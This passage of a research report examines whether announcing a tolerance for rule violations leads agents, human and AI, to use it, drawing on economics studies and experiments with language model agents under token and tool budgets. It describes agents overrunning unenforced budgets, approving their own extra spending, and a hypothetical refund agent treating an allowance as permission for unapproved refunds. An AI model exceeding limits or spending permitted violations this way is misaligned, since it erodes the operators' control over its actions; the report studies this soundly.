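Whoever designs an allowance can largely choose whether and how it expires. Quebec's penalty points, for example, have no common deadline, because each conviction counts for two years from its own date. Suppose the agent with one violation worked under a similar rule that allowed one violation in any four consecutive chances, so that after each violation it had to sit out the next three. Its best policy would be to use the same threshold every time and break the rule only for a gain of at least about 0.45 points, which is the average value to it of those three chances. It would therefore never break a rule for almost nothing, and it would commit about 0.83 violations per four chances instead of one.

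Both this rule and carry-over rely on the agent caring about what it can do later. A government department cares because it expects to exist next year. An agent whose training rewards only what happens within a single week gains nothing from being able to commit a violation the week after, so c is zero and neither carry-over nor the ratchet would change its behavior. A penalty on each violation still would, because it reduces the agent's reward within the same week.

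## When a tolerance is read as permission

So far, this report has considered only how an allowance changes the consequences of a violation. Announcing an allowance can also change what an agent takes the rule to mean. Suppose a shop requires a manager's approval for refunds over $50. This rule prohibits unapproved refunds above that amount. If the shop adds that it tolerates up to five of them a week, its refund agent might read the rule as allowing the first five and penalizing only the rest. It might also treat five as a target or an entitlement.

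In the earlier example with five shortcuts, suppose the agent's reluctance to break rules works like the charge of 4 points per violation, which left only two shortcuts worth taking. If the announcement removes that reluctance, the agent takes four. The limit is five in both cases, so a model that treats the reluctance as fixed would not predict the increase.

### A fine for late parents

The best-known evidence that a stated consequence can backfire comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed ten private centres for 20 weeks. The centres closed at 4 pm, but parents often came late, so a teacher had to stay with their children. The parents' contract didn't mention any consequence for lateness.

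For four weeks, the researchers only counted late pickups. Then six centres, chosen at random, posted a notice introducing a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for pickups more than ten minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation. These are the average numbers of late pickups per centre each week, worked out from the published counts:

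| Weeks | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (before the fine) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8 (fine in force) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16 (fine in force) | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20 (fine withdrawn) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled at the centres with the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. It rose at all six, so one unusual centre can't explain the result.

The fine was small compared with a babysitter's pay of 15 to 20 shekels an hour or the 75-shekel fine for illegal parking. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

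### A price, or a sign of leniency

The popular explanation is that the fine turned extra care into a commodity, which Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues call "intuitively powerful" in *Is a Fine Still a Price?* Before the fine, parents saw a teacher doing them a favour and felt they shouldn't abuse it. Once the extra care had a price, they felt free to buy as much as they liked. This doesn't explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, so Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another social norm: "Once a commodity, always a commodity."

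"A Fine Is a Price" also offers an explanation in which parents are purely selfish. At first, parents don't know what will happen if they collect their children late from day care too often. A strict owner might expel their child, while a lenient one can only charge a fine. When the owner introduces a small fine, parents conclude that she is lenient and that nothing worse will follow. Withdrawing the fine doesn't make her look any stricter, so they keep coming late.

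Gneezy and Rustichini say that their data can't rule out either explanation. The weekly counts seem to fit the second one slightly better. In the first week of the fine, late pickups at the six centres averaged 6.5, fewer than before. They then rose to 11.3, 14.2 and 17.2 over the next three weeks. Parents who thought they were buying a service could have started at once, whereas parents who were testing the owner's patience would have gone step by step. (A social norm might also take a few weeks to wear away.)

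Both explanations could apply to the refund agent. If it doesn't know what happens after an unapproved refund, it may stay cautious in case the consequence is severe. Telling it that only a sixth unapproved refund triggers a review removes that uncertainty for the first five. An allowance is also more lenient than the fine in Haifa, where parents had to pay for each late pickup.

The fine differed from an allowance because parents could be late as often as they liked without using up a balance. The closest thing to an allowance in the study was the ten minutes' grace in the notice. The researchers counted late pickups rather than minutes, so nobody can tell whether parents began to aim for 4:10.

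A second experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini suggests that a very small payment can affect people differently from no payment. They paid participants 60 shekels to take an IQ test with 50 questions. They offered some of them an extra 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer and didn't mention extra money to the rest. The group offered 0.10 shekels did worse than all the others, including the group offered nothing extra. Similarly, telling an agent that its first five violations won't be penalized may affect it differently from saying nothing about an allowance.

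### A speed tolerance that nobody announced

If announcing a tolerance invites people to use it, a secret tolerance should go largely unused. Speed cameras in Říčany, a town just outside Prague, come close to testing this. They measure each car's average speed over several hundred metres. The police decided to ticket only cars at least 14 km/h over the limit and never told the public.

*Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) analysed 26 million rides by 1.3 million cars. It found no bunching of speeds just below 14 km/h over the limit, where many drivers would have driven if they had worked out the tolerance. No bunching developed over the four years of data, even among local cars that passed the cameras often. Few people seem to have tried to find out the threshold. Of the freedom-of-information requests about the cameras between 2014 and 2019, only one touched on it, and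 only indirectly.

Drivers probably did expect some leniency. In *Experience with Punishment and Specific Deterrence*, an early version of the study, Dušek and Traxler (2015) suggest that people would expect the police to overlook slight speeding but would not know exactly how much.

After a ticket, many drivers slowed to just below the speed limit, although slowing to 10 km/h over it would have been enough to avoid another ticket. The researchers compared cars whose top speed had been just above the ticketing threshold with otherwise similar cars just below it. A ticket reduced the share of rides over the limit from about 30% to 20%, and the share fast enough for another ticket fell by 70%. Rides at 7 to 14 km/h over the limit, which never brought a ticket, fell about as sharply as rides at 14 to 21 km/h over. The effect lasted for at least two years.

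Dušek and Traxler call this "coarse" learning. Drivers learn from a ticket that the limit is enforced, but not at what speed enforcement begins. They argue that keeping the threshold secret can therefore make tickets more effective. Drivers who later got a second ticket were an exception, since they slowed down only modestly after their first.

The same data give a reason to doubt that secrecy prevented the bunching. At 23 km/h over the limit, the fine more than doubles, from about $39 to $82, and drivers didn't bunch below that threshold either, even though it follows from public rules. Holding an exact average speed for several hundred metres is hard, particularly with an inaccurate speedometer, so drivers might have failed to use the 14 km/h tolerance even if the town had made it public.

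### When drivers know the thresholds

A fair test would use the same cameras with an announced tolerance, but no such study seems to exist. The nearest case is Germany, where fines rise in steps at published speeds and the police first subtract a small tolerance from the measured speed. *Bunching on the Autobahn?* (Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel, 2017) studies German motorways with a speed limit of 100 km/h and a tolerance of 3%, rounded in the driver's favour.

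German drivers know this system fairly well. In a survey of about 1,000 people, 93% knew that the police subtract something, and about a third of those knew exactly how much. Of the drivers who admitted to speeding, 85% said they aim for just below one of the thresholds.

Their actual driving shows the same habit, but much more weakly. The researchers compared the number of cars just below each threshold with the number expected from a smooth distribution of speeds:

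| Threshold (km/h over the limit) | Type of road | Extra cars just below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single-lane | 5% (could be chance) |
| 15 | Single-lane | 17% |
| 25 | Motorway | 36% |
| 30 | Motorway | 42% |

Speeds did not bunch at the thresholds 40 km/h or more over the limit. Drivers going that fast may expect never to pass a camera, or may care less about the fine.

The best match for the Czech tolerance is the speed limit itself. After the deduction, a driver on a German road with a limit of 100 km/h can travel at about 103 without a fine. This tolerance is widely known, but drivers didn't bunch at 103 on the single-lane roads, where the data covered all cars and not just ticketed ones. They had little to gain from keeping to exactly 103, though, because the fine just above it was only €10 and the cameras that gave these data monitored traffic and never issued tickets.

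Evidence from the two countries suggests that knowing a threshold leads some people to drive up to it if the penalty for crossing it is high and they can control their speed well enough. The refund agent has much better control than a driver, because it can count to five exactly, while a driver relies on a speedometer that may be off by several kilometres an hour.

### Error budgets, where the limit is a target

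Google deliberately treats its error budgets as targets. If a service is supposed to work 99.99% of the time, Google wants its engineers to exceed that figure, "but not by much", and views it as both a minimum and a maximum.

If a service must answer 99.999% of queries in a quarter, its budget is the 0.001% that may fail, and a fault that affects 0.0002% of queries uses up a fifth of it. While some budget remains, developers may release new versions, which users want but often cause faults. Once the budget is used up, developers stop releasing new versions until the service is reliable again.

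According to Google, developers take more risks when the error budget is large. When it is nearly gone, they themselves ask for more testing because they don't want a freeze to delay their launch. Drivers close to losing their licence show similar caution. Google adds that the system works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch.

A freeze is also a different kind of consequence from a fine. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, a template from Google's engineers, writes that the freeze is not meant as a punishment. Changes to the software cause roughly 70% of outages, so halting them directly reduces failures. If failures over the previous four weeks exceed the budget, the template allows only security fixes and the most urgent repairs. It also requires an investigation of any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget, even if the total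 is still within budget. A team can therefore use up its budget without an investigation if each incident is small enough.

*Engineering Error Budgets*, from the software company GitLab, sets out a similar policy, which allows each team 20 minutes of failure every 28 days. The allowance does work as permission here. Teams over the limit have to put reliability before new features, while teams within it only have to understand where their minutes went, with "no further action required". GitLab gives the example of a part of its system that meets the standard 99.97% of the time, against a target of 99.95%, and advises against deliberately improving it further.

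These documents show how companies want their teams to behave, not how much the teams fail. Failures are a by-product of releasing software faster, not something the documents require, and a team that released quickly without any would be doing very well.

In one exceptional case, Google deliberately spent unused allowance because leaving it unspent had created a risk. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's book on reliability, advises engineers not to "overachieve", because users come to depend on the performance they actually get, whatever the company promised. This had happened with Chubby, an internal service that other Google systems rely on, so its engineers introduced planned outages. The shop has no obvious equivalent, because it gains nothing from an unapproved refund in a quiet week.

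The same chapter advises teams to set a stricter target internally than the one they give users. Teams then aim for the stricter target, and the difference serves as a safety margin.

### Radiation limits that come with a duty to go lower

Radiation protection takes the opposite approach. It assumes that even a small dose adds some risk of cancer, so reducing a dose is useful however low it already is. The International Commission on Radiological Protection's 2007 recommendations limit workers to 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years, with no more than 50 in any one year. Employers also have to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account. An employer whose workers all receive 19 millisieverts a year has met the limit but may still have broken this second rule.

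Typical doses are far below the limit. UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, estimated in its 2008 report that monitored workers in the nuclear power industry received about 1 millisievert a year on average in the early 2000s, or 5% of the limit. In the late 1970s, the average was about 4 millisieverts.

The duty to go lower is probably only part of the reason. Employers monitor many people who are rarely near a source of radiation, which pulls the average down. Plants also have other reasons to keep a safety margin, and better equipment would have reduced doses anyway. The American paper mills described earlier had ordinary limits, and they still used only about a third of what their permits allowed.

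The history of the limit suggests that something else helped reduce doses. In 1990 the Commission lowered its recommended limit from 50 millisieverts to an average of 20, but average doses had already fallen a long way by then. The United States kept its limit at 50, and doses at its nuclear plants also fell steeply. A duty to keep reducing doses could explain this, but better technology could explain it equally well. Telling them apart would require comparing these plants with others that had the same limit and equipment but no such duty.

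An employer required to keep radiation doses within 20 millisieverts, and as low as reasonably possible, can't sensibly read the limit as permission to use all 20, whether or not the second requirement lowers doses. An agent allowed "up to five unapproved refunds a week" could read that as permission to make all five. Penalty points for drivers fall between these two cases, because each offence remains illegal and usually brings its own fine, however many points the driver has left.

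### Lies that nobody could punish

Some agents don't need a duty, because they find breaking the rule unpleasant in itself. Economists have measured this with a game in which a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and is paid more for some numbers than for others. Nobody can catch an individual liar, but honest reports would follow a known distribution, so the gap between that distribution and the actual reports shows how much a group lies.

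*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies in which people could gain money by lying, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of the possible gain, and higher stakes made little difference. For example, if a die paid $1 per point, honest players would average $3.50 and players who always claimed a six would get $6. Giving up three quarters of the difference would mean an average of about $4.10.

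These people effectively had an unlimited allowance for lying and no penalty, yet they did only a fraction of the lying that would have earned them money. If people cared only about money, everyone would report the highest-paying number. The results make more sense if people are reluctant to tell each lie, as in the refund example, where that reluctance was worth 4 points. The average also includes both people who lie as much as they can and people who don't lie at all.

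Abeler and colleagues ran further experiments to find out why people avoid lying. They conclude that people want to be honest and also want others to see them as honest. An announced tolerance could plausibly weaken the second motive, because a participant who was told that up to five false reports were acceptable might worry less about looking like a cheat.

The die-rolling games leave open the possibility that people would read a stated tolerance as permission, because participants are normally told only to report their roll. The games show that many people hold back from cheating as much as they could when a rule is in place but nobody enforces it. The Haifa parents also held back from arriving late to some extent while the consequences were vague, but they stopped doing so after the day-care centre introduced a small fine for lateness.

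## What language model agents do when shown a budget

The following experiments gave language model agents a resource budget, not a violation allowance. They can still show whether a model responds to a limit it can read and whether seeing the remaining balance makes it use more of the budget, but their results conflict.

### Telling a coding agent its token cap

Nabi and colleagues carried out the most careful test, with 5,835 runs in which agents repaired short Python programs. At each turn, the agent submitted a complete corrected program and learned only how many hidden tests the program passed. The main model was Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model small enough to run without a graphics card.

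The main experiment used 136 programs and a medium cap of 1,532 tokens, which is enough for about two attempts. A run ended when the next attempt might not fit under the cap. The researchers varied separately whether they enforced the cap and whether they told the agent about it. Their placebo, an unrelated sentence of similar length, described the task as one of a batch of automated evaluations. Each condition had 544 runs:

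| What the agent read | Cap enforced? | Programs repaired | Tokens per run | Runs stopped by the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | No | 73.5% | 10,088 | – |
| The budget | No | 76.5% | 9,281 | – |
| Nothing extra | Yes | 53.5% | 630 | 253 |
| An unrelated sentence | Yes | 60.7% | 602 | 214 |
| The budget | Yes | 57.9% | 609 | 229 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of knowing the budget. Agents that knew it repaired 2.8 percentage points fewer programs (95% interval −6.2 to +0.7). The researchers had decided in advance that only a difference of 10 points or more would matter in practice, and the whole interval falls well short of that. Agents that knew the budget used 609 tokens per run, compared with 602 for those that didn't, or about 40% of the cap in both cases. So knowing the limit did not lead these agents to use it up or to economise.

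Agents that knew the enforced budget did 4.4 points better than agents that read nothing extra, but agents that read an unrelated placebo sentence did 7.2 points better. The first gain is therefore not evidence that disclosing the budget helps. Nabi and colleagues suspect that any added sentence changes what the model writes. They tried only one placebo, though, and its mention of an evaluation may have had an effect of its own.

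The cap itself reduced the share of repaired programs by 20 percentage points and the tokens used per repaired program from 13,720 to 1,179.

When the researchers stated a budget of 1,532 tokens but did not enforce it, agents used an average of 9,281 tokens, about six times the budget. This was 8% less than they used when no budget was stated. Most of these tokens came from runs that failed repeatedly until they reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens. With the budget stated, 121 runs reached the ceiling, compared with 136 without it. That difference is enough to account for the whole saving, so there is no sign that a typical run got shorter.

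### Countdowns and other wordings

A single sentence at the start may be easy to overlook, so Nabi and colleagues also tried a running countdown and several stronger wordings, all at the medium cap:

| What the agent read | Runs | Programs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| The budget, stated once | 544 | 57.9% |
| The budget, with an instruction to plan and stay within it | 138 | 56.5% |
| The budget, with a warning that exceeding it ends the attempt | 138 | 54.3% |
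| A lower figure, leaving out tokens reserved for the answer | 138 | 58.7% |
| The tokens remaining, at every turn | 138 | 58.0% |
| An unrelated line, at every turn | 138 | 58.7% |

The countdown did no better than an unrelated line. With only 138 runs, each figure is uncertain by about 8 points either way, so this part of the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Under a tighter cap of 1,000 tokens, the repair rate was 4.2 percentage points lower for agents that knew the budget than for those that read the placebo (95% interval −8.1 to −0.2). The researchers ran this larger test because they had seen a possible 7-point benefit on a smaller set of programs. Knowing a tight budget may therefore slightly reduce repairs, but this was one of several comparisons, and the interval barely excludes zero.

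These results cover small open models and short tasks. A second, even smaller model repaired 11% of programs without a cap and none with one. The agents also had few ways to act on what they knew about the budget. They had to submit a whole program every turn and had enough tokens for only one or two turns, so almost the only way to save tokens was to write less.

### A counter that coding agents ignored

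*Coding agents ignore their own budgets* (Ramp Labs, 2026) reports a similar result for longer tasks. Ramp sells spending controls to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in the article's conclusion that agents can't manage their own spending.

Ramp Labs gave a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 an initial budget of 50,000 tokens to fix real software bugs. The prompt included a live counter of the tokens used and remaining, and a warning that the task would fail if the agent exceeded its budget. No agent mentioned the budget in over 14,000 messages from several families of models, and success rates, spending and the number of turns didn't change meaningfully. Ramp Labs then told the agent that its score would fall as it spent more, but this made no visible difference. It also gave the agent a tool for requesting more budget, which the agent never used in over 5,000 turns.

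A model can respond to a number without mentioning it, so the lack of any effect on spending is stronger evidence than the models' not mentioning the counter. However, Ramp Labs gives no figures for spending with and without the counter, so it is hard to judge how large an effect the test could have missed.

Next, Ramp Labs stopped the agent at its limit and made it choose whether to continue. The agent approved more spending 97% of the time when continuing was the default and 79% of the time when the prompt presented the two options neutrally. High approval is unsurprising, because stopping meant failing a task the agent had been told to finish. But the prompt's wording did not change whether the task was worth more money, so the 18-point gap suggests that the wording influenced the agent's decisions.

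### Search agents that spent more and did better

Researchers have found that agents use budget information. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that answer hard questions by searching the web and opening pages. After each tool call, a "Budget Tracker" showed the agent how many searches and page visits it had used and how many it had left. With a limit of 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points for all three models on all three sets of questions.

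For one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, they also report how much agents used under smaller limits (the figures are averages per question):

| Limit per tool | Tracker | Accuracy | Searches | Pages opened | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ |

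Liu and colleagues emphasise that an agent with the tracker and a limit of 10 matched one with no tracker and a limit of 100, while making 40% fewer searches. That comparison changes both the limit and the agent's knowledge of it. With the limit held at 10, seeing the remaining balance led the agent to make 8% more searches and open almost twice as many pages. Its cost rose by 31%, and its answers improved.

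The agent without the tracker stopped too soon. Even with 100 searches available, it used 14 on average, and it often quit because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck. When Liu and colleagues raised the limit, agents with the tracker kept improving after the others had levelled off. Similarly, the double pendulum controller used more of its safety allowance and did better at its task when it was shown the remaining balance.

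However, besides reporting the balance, the tracker gave the agent initial guidance on how to behave at different budget levels, and each update urged it to "make the best use of the available resources". Liu and colleagues had no placebo, so the guidance and the urging may explain part of the gain.

BATS, a system designed to make agents use their budget, keeps starting new attempts with whatever remains after it has checked an answer. On one set of questions, its accuracy was 24.6%, compared with 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer it had verified.

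### A notice that helped agents finish in time

Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026) found in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* that a running balance can also lead an agent to spend less. Their agent built simulated power converters (circuits that change electricity from one form to another) from written specifications. A successful run took 80 minutes to three hours.

With a cap of 115,000 output tokens, the agent succeeded in 1 of 48 runs. In 26 of the others, it used up its tokens before building anything and submitted the blank template. With double the cap, it succeeded in 32 of 62 runs.

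Li and colleagues then did four runs in which the instructions still gave the cap as 115,000 tokens, but the software allowed 230,000. All four succeeded, compared with 1 of 8 runs on the same two tasks when the real cap was 115,000. As in the Python experiment, the cap that the software enforced was the one that mattered.

In another test, every tool result included the number of tokens used and remaining. Here are the results on two tasks:

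| | No notice (24 runs) | Notice (16 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 14 (58%) | 12 (75%) |
| Stopped at the cap | 10 (42%) | 2 (13%) |
| Stopped at the cap with a working design already saved | 4 (17%) | 0 |

The increase in successes could easily be chance. The fall in runs stopped at the cap is more convincing, but a gap at least this large would still turn up about 8% of the time if the notice did nothing. Without the notice, some agents built a working converter but carried on until the software cut them off (third row). No run with the notice ended that way, which suggests how the notice may have helped. The energy used per successful design, which mostly reflects how long the agents ran, fell by about 40%.

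### Agents are bad at forecasting what they need

An agent can make little use of a balance unless it knows how much it still needs. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could tell how much they still needed. The models solved box-pushing puzzles, looked up facts, fixed software and managed a simulated warehouse. The first three tasks used up tokens, while the warehouse also had limits on money, time and storage space.

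The researchers first recorded each model doing a task, then replayed the record to the same model, pausing after every turn to ask how much more it would need. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible within the budget.

In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated how much they would need more often than they overestimated it. Even in successful runs, their predicted ranges contained the true figure at most about half the time for any combination, and less than 10% of the time for several. Models that were better at a task were only slightly better at forecasting how much it would require.

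The models also recognised failure late. In runs that ended in failure, they still rated the task as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping each run when the model first declared the task impossible would still have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, but it would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

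Ramp Labs found a similar weakness when it gave the spending decision to a separate model, which saw a summary of the coding agent's work and had to judge whether more tokens would lead to success. On 100 tasks, half of them worth continuing, the six models tested chose correctly between 49% and 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When Ramp Labs told them each task's actual chance of success, all six were right every time, so their errors came from estimating that chance poorly.

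*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger test of budgeting. Agents had to process millions of items, such as product listings, with 5 million tokens and 10 hours. They knew both limits, could check what was left, and knew that the software would end the run when either ran out. Asking a language model about every item would have far exceeded the token limit, so they had to build something that used fewer tokens, such as a small trained model.

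The token limit still cut off 21 of the 60 runs, and eight of those had delivered nothing. An agent can evidently refer to its budget and still fail to manage it. In one run, a summary of GPT 5.6 Sol's reasoning mentioned monitoring the budget, but the agent then started a program that made thousands of paid calls, and the tokens ran out soon afterwards.

At the other extreme, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ended a run with about 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens left because it had misread a truncated file as containing only 49 items. An agent can therefore leave a budget unspent by mistake rather than out of restraint.

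Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs that had been cut off, this time stating the limit but not enforcing it. Some agents did much better. On a test of detecting AI-written text, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, Claude Opus 5's average rose from 0.71 to 0.93. Most of the weak results across the 60 runs remained weak, so poor budgeting was only part of the problem.

### Models built to read a countdown

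Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a guide for software developers, describes a countdown of remaining tokens that certain Claude models receive as they work. The countdown is meant to help the model set priorities and finish neatly, for instance by summarising its findings before the tokens run out. The budget is advisory, and a model may exceed it to avoid stopping partway through an action. A separate setting imposes a hard limit on each response.

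The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Task budgets* also warned that a clearly inadequate budget, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, can make a model refuse a task, attempt a much smaller version of it or stop early. Anthropic published no measurements with this warning, and the November version omits it. However, the warning describes agents changing their plans because of a budget, which Ramp Labs' agents apparently never did.

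According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, automatically receive similar updates on how much room is left in their context window, the total text a model can work with at once. Other Claude models don't get these updates. Anthropic supports each feature only on particular models, which suggests that using the countdown takes some training, though its documentation doesn't describe any.

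The best-known reports of a model finishing early are also about Sonnet 4.5. *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (Kellogg, 2025) summarises an account from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, that the model knew how long its context was and aggressively condensed its work near the end. *The model that learned to worry*, by fischerafael, recounts that it also took shortcuts and wrapped up tasks prematurely when it believed the limit was close.

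That belief was often wrong, because the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, giving precise but incorrect estimates. Cognition's remedy included enabling a version with a million-token context window, which presumably made the limit seem far away. This is one company's experience with one model, not a controlled experiment. But if the account is right, a model can change its behavior because it believes it is near a limit, even when it isn't.

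### Why the results differ

Task length explains part of the disagreement. An agent whose budget covers two attempts at a short program has almost nothing to plan. Li and colleagues' agent made around 150 tool calls in one successful run, so it had many chances to stop sooner. The search agents had to decide after every result whether to keep looking. Anthropic's minimum task budget is 20,000 tokens, about 13 times the medium cap in Nabi and colleagues' experiment.

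How an agent responds to a budget also depends on whether it can use the number to decide what to do. A model can't see how many tokens it has used unless it is given a count, so a stated total is of little use by itself. This fits the four converter runs that succeeded despite a stated cap of half the real one. A running balance provides the count, but the agent still has to guess how many tokens the rest of the job will take. Tool-call budgets are easier to use, because "2 searches left" means exactly two more searches.

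Training may matter too. Sonnet 4.5, which responded strongly to its supposed limit, is one of the few models that receive automatic updates about their limit. But training specifically for budget information can't be essential if the tracker and the notice did work. Liu and colleagues added their tracker to existing models without further training, and nothing indicates that Li and colleagues' model had practised with the notice.

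None of this fully explains why Ramp Labs' counter failed while Li and colleagues' notice seemed to work, since both gave agents a running token balance on fairly long tasks. The converter agents may more often have had a finished design and needed only a reason to stop. Or the notice may have had less effect than it seemed to in 40 runs.

Where budget information did change behavior, the direction of the change depended on what the task needed. The search agents, which had been stopping too soon, used more of their budget, while more of the converter agents, which had been working too long, stopped in time. In both cases the agents appear to have used the balance to do their job better, which is good for a resource budget but could be bad for a violation allowance.

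### What this means for violation allowances

The shop's refund agent is more like the search agents than the converter agents. If it could settle more complaints by skipping approval but has been asking the manager out of caution, the line "3 left" would show it that it has unused room, as the tracker did. If the shop also copied the tracker's advice to make the best use of available resources, it would almost be asking the agent for three more unapproved refunds.

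The Python experiment therefore offers limited reassurance, because its agents ignored a number that was much harder to act on than a count of refunds.

The experiments also give reason not to rely on a stated limit to restrain an agent. Agents with an unenforced budget of 1,532 tokens used six times that many, and agents that could approve their own extra spending usually did. A rule against unapproved refunds might restrain a model better than a token budget, because developers train models to follow rules, but none of these experiments tested this.

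Running out also has different consequences for the two budgets. An agent that runs out of tokens has to stop and may lose its work, so it has a good reason to save some for the end, whereas one that runs out of permitted violations can keep working by asking the manager each time. The converter agents' success in finishing before the cap is therefore weak evidence that a refund agent would hold back its last violation.

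The main open question is whether a stated allowance makes an agent more willing to break rules. To test this, a researcher could give two groups of refund agents the same silent Sunday count, show one group "3 left" and the other an unrelated line, and compare their unapproved refunds. No such study seems to exist.

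## What training can teach a language model about a limit

The agents in the budget experiments mostly read a number in a prompt and had to work out what to do about it using what they had already learned. A shop could instead train its refund agent on thousands of practice weeks, each with a stated allowance, and penalize it whenever it exceeded the allowance. This would be much closer to the reinforcement learning experiments, in which agents learned to use a balance because using it well earned them reward.

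### Seeing a budget and being scored on it

Lamb and colleagues tested this difference with budgets of tokens, tool calls and steps. They trained two small versions of the open model Qwen3.5 to carry out requests by writing Python over many turns. Each attempt came with a randomly drawn budget and a running balance. One training method rewarded the model for completing the task, regardless of how much it spent. Others also penalized overspending.

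Before this training, the models struggled to finish within budget even though they could see the balance. Penalising overspending helped substantially, and it worked better than showing the model the same balance but rewarding only success. So a model can see its balance throughout training and still learn little about staying within budget, unless its reward depends on the balance. The penalised models also adapted to budgets they had not seen in training.

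Three of the penalties each did best on a different measure, and all three apply only when an attempt exceeds the budget. The simplest gives any such attempt a score of −1. A success that uses 10% of the budget therefore scores the same as one that uses all of it. That makes sense for tokens but would be a drawback with unapproved refunds, as it is with an excess-cost limit.

Training seems to improve how a model responds to its remaining balance more than how well it forecasts what it will need. Lin and colleagues found that trained models were better at stopping hopeless runs early, but the ranges these models predicted for the amount still needed contained the true amount at most 47% of the time.

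### "Exactly n" and "at most n"

The clearest evidence that the reward decides how much of a limit a model uses comes from training on answer length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added "Think for n tokens" to maths problems, with n drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. They trained a small model with this reward:

reward = correct − α × |n − tokens used|

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is 0.0003. An answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3 points, whether it is too long or too short.

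They then trained a second version to treat n as a maximum:

reward = correct × clip(α × (n − tokens used) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1. If α is again 0.0003, a correct answer earns 0.5 points if it is exactly n tokens long, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens shorter, and 0.2 if it is 1,000 tokens longer. A wrong answer earns 0 points at any length.

With the "exactly n" reward, the average length on maths problems was within about 3% of the requested length, though single answers varied more, with a typical error of about 18%. With the "at most n" reward, the model often did at least as well with as little as half the tokens.

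Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, later compared both versions with the model they came from. They also trained that model with their own method, which holds the average length to a limit, here 2,000 tokens, without putting the limit in the prompt. These are the average tokens per answer on four sets of maths questions:

| Questions | Original model | "Exactly n" | "At most n" | Unstated average limit |
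|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3,019 | 3,734 | 1,912 | 1,556 |
| Minerva | 4,134 | 3,755 | 1,701 | 1,869 |
| Olympiad | 5,410 | 3,987 | 2,334 | 2,448 |
| AIME 2024 | 8,140 | 4,138 | 2,979 | 3,976 |

The "exactly n" model gave answers of about the same length to every question. On MATH, the easiest set for these models, it used 24% more tokens than the original model and got 82.6% of the questions right. The "at most n" model got 83.5% right with half as many tokens. Training had taught the "exactly n" model to reach its token target even when the extra tokens didn't help.

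The second model was rewarded for every token it saved, so its restraint doesn't show that the words "at most" make a model use fewer tokens. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a Korean model with the same instruction, "Think for maximum N tokens", under both rewards. The first 300 or so training steps used the "exactly n" reward, which penalises answers for being too short. Only the last 100 or so used the reward that matched the wording. If the shop told its agent "at most five" but scored it on how close it came to five, the agent would have a reason to give pointless refunds.

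### Limits a model learns without being told

The last column of the table shows silent enforcement. The model learned to write much shorter answers although no prompt mentioned a limit, and it still used more tokens on harder questions. Its average over the four sets was 2,462 tokens, which is above the limit of 2,000, but that limit applied to a different mix of questions during training, when answers also couldn't exceed about 4,000 tokens.

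Liu, Zhao and colleagues use the Lagrangian approach described earlier. At first they penalized every token, and the model's answers became extremely short. Penalizing only the tokens above 2,000 fixed this. In theory, the first method should also have settled near the limit, so this is another case where training fell short of the optimal policy.

Models may learn such a limit even when nobody intends to teach it. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) notes that a small Qwen model can handle 262,144 tokens but almost never writes more than about 16,000, probably because its developers trained it on outputs up to that length.

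Models don't always learn to use most of an allowance, though, even when using it carries no penalty. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) describes a method that gives a model several problems at once with a shared budget, such as 5,120 tokens for three problems. The method doesn't penalise tokens within the budget, but a long answer to the first problem leaves less room for the others. The model learned to write concisely, and it kept doing so when it later faced one problem at a time. A refund agent might similarly learn to save its violations if it often needed the last one for something valuable.

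### When safe answers pay for unsafe ones

A limit on average length lets a model write more on hard questions if it writes less on easy ones. Similarly, an expected-cost limit in safety training lets a model offset unsafe answers with safe ones.

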